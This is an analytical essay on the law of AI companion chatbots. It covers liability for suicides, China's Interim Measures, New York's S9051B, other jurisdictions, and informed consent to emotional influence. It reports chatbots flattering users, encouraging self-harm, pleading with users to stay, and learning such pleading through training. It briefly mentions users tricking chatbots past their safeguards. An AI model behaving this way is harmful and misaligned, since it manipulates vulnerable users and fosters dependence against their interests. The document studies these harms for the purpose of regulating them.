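Companies can hardly dispute the harm when a user has died. In milder cases they can argue that the claimant was merely unhappy, or that the alleged addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. K.G.M. also claimed depression and anxiety, so the case did not rely on addiction alone. Medical records from before and after the claimant used the product are the best evidence, but many people turn to an AI companion because they are already unwell, and their records may show little change.

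Prior illness is also the main defence to the claim that the system contributed. If a teenager was suicidal before he opened the app, the company can argue that his illness caused his death. But negligence law generally does not excuse a defendant because the victim was fragile, though it may limit damages to the harm the defendant added. The illness can also strengthen the claim if the user revealed it to the system. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the claimant says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that its system had no sign of his condition.

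A separate objection is that the user's own choices caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, except where the defendant brought on the person's mental state or had a duty to protect them. An adult who deliberately tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards bears more responsibility than a 14-year-old who takes its advice. The objection is weakest when the plaintiff claims that the chatbot impaired the person's judgment, because the choice is then part of the injury. In the K.G.M. case, the *Verdict Form* on damages required jurors to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube and had no line for K.G.M. or her parents.

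Unlike K.G.M., claimants against chatbot companies have chat logs that record every word. These logs can show that a system encouraged self-harm, but not what the person would have done without the system. Even good statistics about a group do not establish that for an individual.

It is easier to argue that a safer design was available, since companies have already changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. US federal courts do not accept such changes as proof that the earlier product was defective, but a claimant can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

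A company can reply that a design safer for one user may be worse for another. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might not have helped them. But these are the students' own reports, and a chatbot can continue the conversation and urge someone to call for help without offering to write a suicide note.

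The last premise is often the hardest to prove. A company can argue that the user would have switched to another chatbot or ignored any warning. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl replied that K.G.M.'s claim concerned prominent warnings, which neither K.G.M. nor her mother had seen. The mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known the danger. Such testimony is sincere but unreliable, since almost any parent would say the same afterwards. OpenAI says that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. This supports its claim that it took precautions, but it also suggests that referrals alone are not enough.

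If the four premises were independent and a juror were 80% sure of each, she would be only 41% sure that all four were true. Courts usually ask jurors about each element separately, so the claimant could still win.

### Whether a ban should require harm

A regulator enforcing a ban that depends on harm faces much the same argument as a grieving family. Under Article 5, harm only has to be reasonably likely, which makes the task easier, but the regulator must still show what the system would probably do to people. If the law instead forbids a particular design, the regulator only has to show that the product has it, and can act before anyone is hurt. New Mexico's $375 million penalty depended on the number of violations rather than the number of injured children.

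The experiments support limits on simulated affection more strongly than limits on memory. A law that also forbade memory would take a useful feature from many people without good evidence that it protected anyone. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI signals to legislators which alleged problems might deserve a ban, but a complaint lists everything a lawyer thinks might succeed, whether or not experiments support it.

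In the United States, a ban on what a chatbot may say to a user would also face a First Amendment challenge, and Conway's preliminary ruling leaves the outcome uncertain. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* argues that legislators can regulate platform design while protecting speech. This is easier to do with autoplay than with a chatbot message such as "I'll be lonely without you".

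Requiring proof of harm seems unnecessary when a ban covers only a narrow feature that has little value to users and a known effect on them. Pleading with a user who has said goodbye is a good candidate for such a ban, since it prolongs conversations and an AI companion can say goodnight without it. A ban on something as broad as "manipulative techniques" still needs a harm requirement, or it could cover the coach in case B.

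## Legal bans on creating emotional dependence

China and New York have both passed laws aimed at chatbots that people come to depend on. China's law forbids providers from inducing emotional dependence, whichever feature causes it, while New York's restricts twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour that might lead to dependence, without mentioning dependence itself.

### The services China's measures cover

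China's Interim Measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Such interaction includes care, company and support by text, image, voice or video (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa).

The Measures do not cover customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education or research, provided these involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper that a student confides in every night could therefore lose its exemption, even if its provider calls it an educational tool.

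*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats "continuing" as the decisive word because it separates a single customer-service chat from long-term companionship. But the Measures do not specify how many conversations make an interaction continuing, or how much emotion makes it emotional. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), criticises the concepts as unclear and recommends a general definition followed by a list of examples.

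### What Chinese providers may not do

Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear whether a regulator must prove all three. City-Yuwa's translation presents them as connected steps, in which excessive catering induces dependence and damages relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) instead treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. If a regulator must prove every step, the rule might not protect a dependent pensioner who had no close relationships to damage.

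The same article forbids providers from using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's Article 5, it does not require the harm to be significant. An AI companion that used guilt to sell an overpriced subscription could break the Chinese rule but would probably not break the European one.

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Providers must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

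Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for users under 18. Other companion services must have a special mode for minors, with time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to block particular characters and limit spending.

China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services require providers to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but Article 18 applies it to all users. Users who show such signs must also see a prominent notice that an AI service wrote the messages. 段 and colleagues expect people who know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent. This is doubtful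 because many attached users already know they are talking to a machine.

### Changes from the December draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft on 27 December 2025. At the time, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the impact of the rules would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates much of the draft and describes the rest. The final text differs in several ways:

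| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of excluded services |
| Inducing dependence | Forbidden as a design objective | Forbidden as a goal and also as conduct |
| Unreasonable decisions | Forbidden to induce them by manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" | Forbidden to induce them by emotional manipulation or similar means, if they harm the user's rights and interests |
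| Monitoring | Providers must be able to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must identify safety risks and warn users who show signs of excessive dependence |
| Minors | Special mode and controls for guardians | The same, plus a ban on virtual partners and relatives |
| Older people | No simulated relatives | Guidance and safety warnings, without that ban |

The final Measures cover fewer services than the draft but restrict dependence more firmly. Under the draft, a provider that unintentionally made users dependent could argue that dependence was never its design objective. That argument is no defence under Article 8 of the final Measures, which bans the conduct itself, although the word "induce" could still suggest that some intent is required.

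The change for older people seems sensible. A widower may find comfort in talking to an imitation of his late wife, or he may be unable to stop, and a ban on simulated relatives would treat both cases alike. But 董 and 汪 object that the Measures still define vulnerable groups too narrowly and should also take a person's mental condition into account. Under the Measures, a severely depressed 35-year-old has no special protection until the provider notices signs of dependence or a crisis.

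### Fines and the first effects in China

Regulators must first apply any penalties in existing laws. Where there are none, they can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company would hardly notice such a fine, so an order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

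Providers must also submit safety assessments when they launch a companion service or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security points out that these assessments do not cover emotional dependence as a separate subject. It may appear only indirectly, for example in figures on how long people use the service.

The largest companies acted before any penalty was imposed. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, removed their user-made personas around the July deadline, with about ten days' notice to users. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its own on 30 June.

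The Measures do not forbid adults from having custom personas. The companies probably found it safer to remove the personas than to argue about whether they induced dependence. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around chatting with personas. Some users may therefore have replaced one companion with another, which would do little to reduce dependence.

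### New York's twelve features

New York's S9051B passed the state Assembly unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the official text, a design feature is "unsafe" if at any point in a conversation it does one of the following:

1. suggests that the chatbot is human or alive, or has human emotions
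2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. raises the user's emotions without a prompt, or goes beyond a direct response
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
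7. deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine that cannot feel
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in another way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
11. puts user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
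12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the governor's office included "building emotional dependency" among the forbidden features, but no item on the law's list names it. The attorney general therefore has to prove only that the chatbot had one of the listed features, not that a child became dependent.

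Few people would defend encouraging self-harm or secrecy, but several other items cover ordinary conversation. A program that introduces itself as a pupil's maths tutor implies a professional relationship. If a pupil asks which of two poems it likes better and it answers "the second", that still counts as giving a personal opinion, even though the pupil asked for it.

The restriction on memory is the hardest to justify. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, gives a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. Unlike the EU's proposed KIDS Act, New York's law has no exception for safety. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found that memory had little effect on attachment,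 so New York is giving up this protection without good evidence of a benefit.

That trial supports the restrictions on simulated emotion much better, and the three-week experiment with sycophantic chatbots gives some support to the restriction on flattery.

### General assistants, age checks and penalties

New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition than the new law. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, the earlier law covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and continuing a dialogue about personal matters. The new law covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

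The new law exempts tools for customer service and for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a business's internal systems. ChatGPT and similar assistants can discuss almost anything, so it is hard to see how they could qualify for an exemption. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the question as unsettled because no court or regulator has ruled on it.

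The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed this breadth in an earlier version of the bill, arguing that reading aids, language-learning apps and coding assistants do not cause the harms of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, supports rules for all advanced chatbots that children use. Its case for covering general assistants is strong, since the lawsuits over teenage suicides concern ChatGPT as well as companion apps, but that case does not extend to a coding tool that can also answer a question about football.

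A provider may offer the twelve features only to users it has verified are adults. If it does not check ages, it must treat every user as a possible minor. Until the attorney general's rules or the state's existing age-check rules apply, a provider may accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer at least two methods of checking age, one of which either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. It must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards.

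Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can order a provider to stop violating it, repay money, give up profits, pay damages and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. It can also impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, close to the highest fine in China's Measures. The law does not define a violation, so a court might count each flattering reply, each user or each feature. If it counted replies, 1,000 of them could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

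The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date LaCasse and Levy also give. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June instead and notes that an approval memo accompanying the bill might change the date.

### Other US states, Congress and Australia

California's companion law, SB 243, is more limited and does not ban making users dependent. According to Just Security, operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit material. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* adds that injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's new law does not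 give families this remedy.

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In a message quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to work on protections that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which he signed in September 2026. According to Brinsa, it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. A company can therefore cite its precautions as a defence in California, whereas New York's text offers no such defence for a single bad reply.

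Laws in Oregon and Washington are narrower. From 1 January 2027, they will restrict particular manipulative tactics with minors, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, Just Security reports. The companion in case A sends such a message when it tells a user that it will be lonely without her.

California has also banned addictive features on social media for users under 16. The Addictive Design Act, a federal bill on the same subject, will lapse in January unless Congress enacts it.

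Australia's new digital duty of care refers to chatbots that both simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of on people. A tutor that a child relies on for algebra does not fit this description, and neither does a game character who declares his love but doesn't encourage the player to neglect her friends.

### Whether dependence is a legal category

The EU's AI Act, China's Measures and New York's law do not make "digital dependence" or "psycho-emotional harm" a separate category. China's Measures come closest because they mention emotional dependence and addiction, but they define neither. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 bans manipulative techniques that substantially distort people's behaviour, much as the EU's Act does. That ban would cover dependence only where manipulation caused it. It is uncertain whether the AI law that Russia's Duma passed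 in July 2026, or the draft from March, makes dependence or psycho-emotional harm a separate category.

Chinese providers must warn users who show a tendency to excessive dependence, but the Measures do not explain how to recognise it. A provider could count hours, which would flag a novelist who uses a chatbot all day and miss someone who cancels dinner with friends to spend an hour online. A definition based on whether users have lost control of their use and whether it displaces other parts of their lives would distinguish the two, but the provider would have to learn more about both users to apply it.

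### Banning an effect, a purpose or a feature

These laws use three drafting methods, sometimes together. Article 8 of China's Measures bans causing a particular effect, Article 10 bans pursuing a particular purpose, and New York's law bans listed features.

A 16-year-old asks a general-purpose AI assistant for help with a school presentation and mentions that she is nervous. The next day the assistant asks whether she is still nervous, praises her slides and says it enjoyed working with her. She thanks it, closes the app and goes to football practice.

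A ban based on effects does not prohibit this assistant if the authority looks only at this girl, because she has not become dependent. But the provider sends similar messages to millions of people. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, that style led some people to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. An authority that considered all users might therefore object to the same warmth that did this girl no harm. It would need good experiments to prove the effect, and the provider could not be sure of the result before release.

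Under a ban based on purpose, a warm assistant is lawful if the provider wanted nervous pupils to feel comfortable asking questions, but the same messages are unlawful if it wanted pupils to prefer the assistant to their friends. Internal documents might reveal the unlawful aim, but a company can easily describe engagement as customer satisfaction. This kind of ban also fails when a chatbot learns to plead with users because training rewarded it, and nobody at the company intended that result.

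The assistant probably did at least three things on New York's list: it used personal information from an earlier session, brought up her nerves unprompted and claimed to have enjoyed something. Its praise might also count as flattery. The attorney general could prove all this from the transcript without asking about her wellbeing, so the law is easy to enforce but also covers a harmless exchange.

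| Method | What the authority must prove | Warm assistant | Companion that learned to plead in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The chatbot made people dependent | Lawful, unless it makes other users dependent | Unlawful if users became dependent |
| Purpose | The provider aimed at dependence | Lawful if the provider had another aim | Probably lawful |
| Listed feature | The chatbot has the feature | Unlawful under New York's list | Unlawful if the list covers pleading |

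Legislators can also combine the methods. A California State Assembly analysis includes a definition of "sycophantic" that depends on the primary purpose for which a chatbot validates a user's preferences or desires. Praise given mainly for another purpose would not count, but the regulator would again have to prove a purpose.

New York bans specific features, and the main problem with its approach is which ones it chose. A ban on simulated abandonment covers a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay, whether or not anyone intended it to, without affecting an assistant that is merely warm. However, providers can find other ways to keep users, so legislators would have to update the list as new evidence appeared. New York lets the attorney general add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, but the law gives no similar power to remove a feature from the list if it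 proves harmless.

### Objections to the bans

The most common complaint is that the law is vague. In a Future of Privacy Forum example that Brinsa reports, a chatbot praises a child for confiding in it, and a regulator could treat the reply either as harmless support or as the flattery that the law forbids. The Forum also says it is unclear whether one unexpected output would make a provider liable. Defenders can reply that the attorney general may issue regulations with examples, and that consumer law has long relied on words such as "misleading". Their reply would be more persuasive if the law required those regulations before the penalties began, but it only permits them. In the meantime, companies may remove whatever seems risky, as the closures in China show.

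In the United States, the bans also face free-speech objections. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children does not automatically justify restricting speech. New York can answer that it regulates the design of a product. A federal judge has also declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, though only at an early stage of one case.

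That answer works for the restriction on memory, which concerns how the software uses data, but it works poorly for the restriction on personal opinions, because a court can identify an opinion only by reading what the chatbot wrote. If a court struck down the restriction on opinions, the law's severability clause would keep the others in force.

Paternalism is a greater concern in China, where the ban on inducing dependence protects adults as well as children. A man who prefers an AI companion to his colleagues may think the state should not interfere with how he spends his evenings. The usual reply is that the law restricts the provider and leaves him free to choose, and that someone who cannot stop is not simply following a preference. That answers the objection for people who have lost control of their use, but not for a man who could stop and would rather not. He may still lose his companion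 if the provider withdraws it from everyone. New York mostly avoids the problem by exempting verified adults.

The bans could also deprive lonely people of support. Just Security describes Chinese users mourning personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. It also cites a study published in *JAMA* in June 2026, in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, of whom 91.7% found it helpful. This doesn't show that they recovered, but it is some evidence of what people could lose under the bans.

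China's Measures exposed providers to closure under an undefined standard, so it was predictable that Doubao and Qwen would abruptly withdraw custom personas, even though the rules did not require them to close every one. Supporters of the rules can point out that Article 6 encourages companion services for older people, and that a provider can comfort users without making them dependent. Regulators could have reduced the harm by publishing examples of lawful companionship and giving providers time to change their products. Without such steps, users who lose a companion may move to smaller apps with weaker protections.

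Age checks make laws meant for children affect adults too. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that providers must either remove the restricted features in New York or confirm that users who want them are adults. An adult who refuses an age check could therefore get an assistant that cannot use what he told it about his diabetes the day before.

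New York's rules on anonymity and deletion answer part of this objection, since providers need not identify users or keep evidence of their age. But adults must still trust companies to follow those rules, and age checks do not always work. In China, where apps can use a national identity system, Just Security reports that minors still get around the checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number. A shorter list of forbidden features would reduce the burden on adults, because few would need to prove their age to keep features such as a chatbot pleading when they say goodbye.

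## Informed consent to being influenced

New York lets adults use chatbot features that it forbids for minors. The provider only has to verify their age, not whether they understand what simulated affection might do to them or whether they want it. Medicine and medical research have a stricter standard for consent, because some of what doctors and researchers do to people could be assault without it.

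### What counts as informed consent

The 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describes five elements of informed consent:

1. Disclosure: someone tells the person what they propose to do, why, what the risks are and what the alternatives would be.
2. Understanding: the person grasps this well enough to see what it means for them.
3. Voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision.
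4. Competence: the person is able to weigh the matter and decide.
5. Authorisation: the person actually gives permission, and for something in particular.

One element of informed consent can be missing when the others are present. An adult who signs up for a companion app is usually competent and under no pressure, but the provider may not tell her that the companion will plead with her when she tries to leave. If page 14 of the terms mentions the pleading, the provider has disclosed it, but she has almost certainly not understood it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of them missed the clause.

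Faden and Beauchamp separate two meanings of informed consent. A person may autonomously authorise something, or may merely satisfy an institution's rules, for instance by signing the right form. Clicking "I agree" is usually consent only in the institutional sense. That may be enough to form a contract, but it is poor evidence that someone has chosen to let an AI system influence their emotions.

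The book also explains that persuasion leaves a decision voluntary, coercion makes it involuntary, and manipulation makes it less voluntary the harder the person finds it to resist. A little flattery on a sign-up page therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate everything the user agrees to afterwards.

### Where the law gives consent an effect

In the EU's guidelines on Article 5, consent is evidence that an influence is lawful persuasion. The European Commission reasons that people can freely choose an influence only if they know about it. Its example is a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. The Commission does not consider the app manipulative if it is open about the techniques and users freely agree to them.

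The example is odd because Article 5 lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, and an image shown too briefly to see is still subliminal if the user has agreed to it. The app would fall outside the ban even without consent, because learning Spanish faster does no harm. The example therefore doesn't support a provider who relies on consent for a harmful system.

The European Parliament wanted to give consent a larger role. Its June 2023 text, quoted in *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023), exempted subliminal techniques used for "approved therapeutical purposes" if the people exposed to them, or their legal guardians, gave specific informed consent. The exemption did not cover manipulative or deceptive techniques. *The therapeutic caveat*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, warned that companies might interpret "therapeutic" too broadly and put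 therapeutic claims in their terms of service to justify manipulation. It suggested requiring companies to state which kinds of persuasion a product used and why the therapy needed them.

The final Article 5 has no such exception. Instead, a recital, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, states that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent". This is wider than the Parliament's version in that it covers manipulative as well as subliminal techniques. But consent is now only one example of the standards that treatment must meet, and adding a consent box does not make a wellness app medical treatment.

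A recital also has less force than an article. The Court of Justice has held that recitals cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, so a clinic would probably have to argue that proper treatment does not meet the conditions of the ban. That should rarely be difficult, since proper treatment is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The European Parliament also wanted to protect research on manipulative systems, but only if participants both gave specific informed consent and were not exposed to harm by the system's use on them. Recital 29 no longer mentions research. The Act requires informed consent for some tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, but those tests must still comply with Article 5.

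Under EU data protection law, a person's consent to the use of their data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies can often rely on other legal grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. But sensitive data, such as health data, requires explicit consent or another special ground. The European Commission also cites a 2023 judgment that Meta needed consent to personalise advertising with data about people's activity outside its services.

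Agreeing to let a system use one's data does not mean agreeing to be influenced by it. For example, a user who lets an AI companion store her messages has not agreed that it may use signs of loneliness in them to keep her from logging off.

China's Measures require consent in several places. According to Latham & Watkins, a guardian must agree before a child under 14 can use a companion service. Providers also need the user's explicit consent to share conversations with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those conversations, unless the law provides otherwise. Separate consent means the provider cannot bundle the request with others. The December draft went further. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes an opt-in rule for interaction data as well as sensitive information. According to Geopolitechs,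 a company collecting data from a 16-year-old using the mode for minors would have needed consent from both the teenager and a guardian under the draft.

| Rule | Who agrees | What the agreement permits |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The user, or a parent if the child is under an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 | Use of particular data for a particular purpose |
| AI Act, recital 29 | The patient or a legal representative | Techniques that form part of proper medical treatment |
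| AI Act, real-world testing | The participant | Some tests of high-risk systems, within the limits of Article 5 |
| China's Measures | The guardian of a child under 14 | Companion services other than virtual partners and relatives |
| China's Measures | The user, explicitly | Sharing conversations with third parties |
| China's Measures | The user, separately | Training on sensitive information from conversations |

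Apart from medical treatment, nothing in the table lets a person consent to a banned practice. User consent is no defence for a provider whose system meets every condition of Article 5(1)(a). The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work has no exception for employees who agree. In China, a guardian cannot approve a virtual girlfriend for a 15-year-old, and an adult cannot waive the rule against inducing emotional dependence. New York's exemption depends on the user's age, so a 16-year-old who wants a flattering chatbot cannot consent to one.

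The EU ban still applies when a user knows about the technique, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but consent can make the ban's conditions harder to prove. If a user understood the technique and chose it, an authority will struggle to show that it appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

### Whether disclosure defeats the technique

The most direct objection to consenting to hidden influence is that the consent would be self-defeating:

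1. Valid consent requires the person to know how someone will influence them.
2. A covert technique stops working once the person knows about it.
3. Therefore nobody can validly consent to a covert technique that still works.

One reply is that people can know about a method without knowing when someone is using it. An employee can agree to a year of security training that includes fake phishing emails, and still click on one because she doesn't recognise it. Similarly, psychologists sometimes tell participants before an experiment that some of the information will be misleading, ask whether they accept this, and explain the deception at the end. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found in 2010 that such a warning did not reduce the placebo effect in an experiment on pain.

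Influence also often works on people who know about it. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills that they openly described as placebos. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who received no pills. George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in forms about end-of-life care with one option already selected. The preselected option influenced their choices even when the researchers told them about it.

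Whether people have given informed consent to being influenced by a chatbot depends on what the provider discloses. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

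Warnings about the aim of a message help people resist it more than simple labels do. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined earlier experiments in a 2003 review and found that people who knew a persuasive appeal was coming generally resisted it more. The DISARM disclosures, which revealed a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, also greatly reduced its influence, whereas simple shopping labels did not seem to be enough.

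These studies used different messages and measures, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly. But the pattern makes sense, because learning that software earns a commission gives a person a reason to doubt its argument, and learning only that software wrote the argument doesn't. A label that only identifies the speaker as AI therefore adds little to informed consent.

The results also create a dilemma for providers. Users can consent to a technique that works just as well when disclosed, but the provider can hardly cite the disclosure as protection against it. If disclosure stops a technique from working, the technique probably depended on something users would have objected to. The provider in case C could not ask shoppers for permission without revealing the commission it needs to hide, and a general clause about "personalised recommendations" would not describe what it was doing.

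The self-defeat argument therefore holds when the purpose itself must stay secret, but not for the phishing exercise or the language app, where the user can know the purpose, the kind of technique and how long it will be used.

### Consent that the system obtained by manipulation

Consent has to be voluntary, and it isn't when someone agrees because a chatbot made refusal feel like a betrayal. Suppose a user tells an AI companion about her divorce late at night. It then asks whether she trusts it enough to let it remember everything she says, and she agrees. When the system requesting permission also words the request, a "yes" is poor evidence of what the user wants.

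A provider can end up pressuring users to agree without planning to. If it tests several wordings and keeps the one that most users accept, it selects for pressure as well as for clarity. An experiment could reveal the difference. In a hypothetical one, 20% of users turn on memory when a plain settings screen offers it, and 60% do when the companion asks. If the companion's request put off nobody who would have accepted on the settings screen, two thirds of those who agreed did so because of the way it asked, since (60 − 20) / 60 = 2/3. Some of them may have understood the feature better after a conversation, so the provider would also need to check what each group knew.

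Sign-up terms can raise the same problem. *Manipulative Matchmaking* (Taimur, 2025) argues that manipulative design in dating apps may undermine the legal validity of users' consent and impair their decisions about opting out. The paper describes a US lawsuit in which users accused Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, of designing its apps to be compulsive. In December 2024 the court ordered the claims into arbitration. Courts do this when the parties have agreed to arbitrate, so the contract the users had accepted determined where they could pursue their claims before any ruling on whether the apps manipulated them.

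A provider can reply that every request for permission has to use some wording, and that mild encouragement does not make a decision involuntary. This is right on Faden and Beauchamp's view, because only influence that is hard to resist invalidates consent. The objection is a reason for the provider to ask outside the conversation, in neutral words and preferably before the user has grown attached, but it does not show that consent is impossible.

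The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three US advocacy groups, sets conditions for valid consent. A request for consent must stand alone and describe the practice in plain language. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, nor does agreement obtained through a misleading statement or a manipulative interface. A provider may not charge users more or give them worse service for refusing to let it train on their chats.

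These conditions apply mainly to the use of data, but they would work just as well for a feature such as simulated affection. The bill would also prohibit some practices even if the user consents. A provider could not use chats to target advertisements or train on the chats of anyone it should know is under 18.

A neutral consent screen helps less once a user is attached to her AI companion. If the provider adds a romantic mode in her third month of use, she may agree to it for fear of losing the companion's affection, even if the wording is fair.

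### Consent on day one and attachment on day ninety

A woman downloads an AI companion on 1 March and accepts a clear notice that it will be affectionate and remember what she tells it. By the end of May she talks to it for three hours a night and has stopped ringing her sister. In March she agreed to a pleasant program that she could easily stop using. She did not know how attached she would become, and nobody could have told her, so it is doubtful that her consent covers her situation in May.

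People often agree to things whose effects they can't foresee. A couple who marry don't know what the next 40 years will be like, and patients start drugs without knowing which side effects they will have. Their decision is still valid as long as they understand the kind of risk they are taking. A notice could similarly warn that some users find an AI companion hard to leave, which would be more useful than another reminder that it is software.

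A doctor who prescribes a drug with serious risks sees the patient again. US research rules provide, where appropriate, for telling participants about new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The provider of an AI companion has comparable information, because it can see in its logs when a user has gone from an hour a week to three hours a night. It would be hard to defend keeping that information from her while relying on consent she gave before her use increased.

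The natural remedy is to ask for consent again, preferably after a change such as a new feature, a new model version that behaves differently, or a sharp rise in use. Users would soon dismiss a monthly pop-up out of habit. The request should include facts that users can compare with their expectations, such as "In March you planned to spend 20 minutes a day here, and last week you averaged three hours a day."

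Even then, the companion may have changed the preferences by which she judges it. Renewed consent is most informative if she set some limits beforehand. The provider could ask on the first day how much time with the companion would be too much and whom she would not want to lose touch with. She would be entitled to change her mind later, but her answers would give her a standard that the companion had not influenced.

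### Whether a dependent person can withdraw

Continued use normally suggests continued consent, because someone who objected could stop. Emotional dependence weakens that inference. If a man has deleted his companion app five times and reinstalled it each time, the provider can infer very little from his continued use about whether he consents.

Ethicists have debated whether dependence undermines consent in the case of heroin trials. In 2002 the philosopher Louis Charland argued that people addicted to heroin should be presumed incompetent to consent to trials that give them the drug, because their addiction distorts that decision. Adrian Carter and Wayne Hall replied that addiction does not remove a person's ability to choose. Many addicted people respond to incentives and eventually quit, and excluding all of them from research would deny them treatments that might help.

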